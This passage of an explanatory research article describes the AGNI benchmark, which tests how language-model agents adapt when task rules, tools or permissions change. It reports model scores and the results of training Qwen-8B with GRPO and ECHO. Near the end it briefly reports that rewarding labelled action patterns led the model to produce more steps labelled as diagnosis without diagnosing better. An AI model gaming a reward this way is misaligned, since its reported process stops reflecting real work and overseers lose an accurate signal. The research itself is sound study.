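Another language model labelled how far each agent got in dealing with the change. An agent recognises the novelty when it notices that something unexpected has happened, diagnoses it when it identifies the cause, and revises its strategy when it tries an approach that accounts for the cause.

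| Model | Recognised the change | Diagnosed it | Revised its strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in about 96% of those cases and Grok-4.20 in about 59%. Weaker models more often repeated an approach that had already failed. They also took less than one extra turn on average when the environment changed, while the models that adapted best took between 1.4 and 2.2.

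These figures help explain why detection alone often achieves little. They also show that skill at the normal task does not reliably predict adaptation. GPT-5.4-mini solved 94.5% of the normal tasks but scored 61.9% after the changes, while Kimi-2.6 solved 92.7% and then scored 74.7%.

More reasoning before each action helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, with 74.7% success, and fell to 70.8% at high effort.

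### Training on changed environments

AGNI can also produce environments for training. This resembles domain randomisation, but it varies rules, tools and permissions rather than a fixed list of numerical parameters. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen-8B, a small language model, on 8,000 tasks and tested it on separate ones. The ordinary training set contained only unaltered tasks, while half the tasks in each of the others were AGNI's altered versions.

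They mainly used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task, and also tried a method called ECHO. The last column below shows success on the changed tasks divided by success on the normal ones.

| Training | Normal tasks | Changed tasks | Gap in points | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
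| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, with changed versions of different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, with normal and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training improved the model on both normal and changed tasks but widened the gap between them. Adding changed environments to training more than doubled its success on changed tasks without making it worse at normal ones. This cut the gap from 45.8 points to about 29, about the same as before any training. But the gap alone is misleading, because a model that fails at nearly everything can only have a small gap. The share of normal-task success that the model kept on changed tasks rose from 20% to 49%. ECHO also raised this share somewhat, even without changed environments.

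Singh and colleagues then had the model state, as it worked, whether each action was for executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with this instruction raised success on the changed tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%, and on the normal tasks from 59.8% to 64.3%. Rewarding particular patterns of these actions added less than one percentage point at best, and one such reward lowered success on the changed tasks to 25.1%. Evidently, the model could produce more steps labelled as diagnosis without getting better at diagnosing.

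The same software, AGNI, created both the training and test changes, so the model may have learned to expect the kinds of obstacle AGNI tends to produce. On a harder set of tasks from another source, training on changed environments raised success on the altered versions only from 2.7% to between 4.1% and 5.0%. Each test also contained a single change that GPT-5.5 had overcome at least once, which excludes novelties that no current model can handle.

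It is also unclear how far these results apply to deep reinforcement learning agents that start with no general knowledge. A language model has been trained on text about file permissions and missing software, so when it diagnoses a read-only folder, it can often recall what to do. A grid-world agent that finds its yellow key no longer works would need to have learned from its training environments that trying another key is worthwhile.
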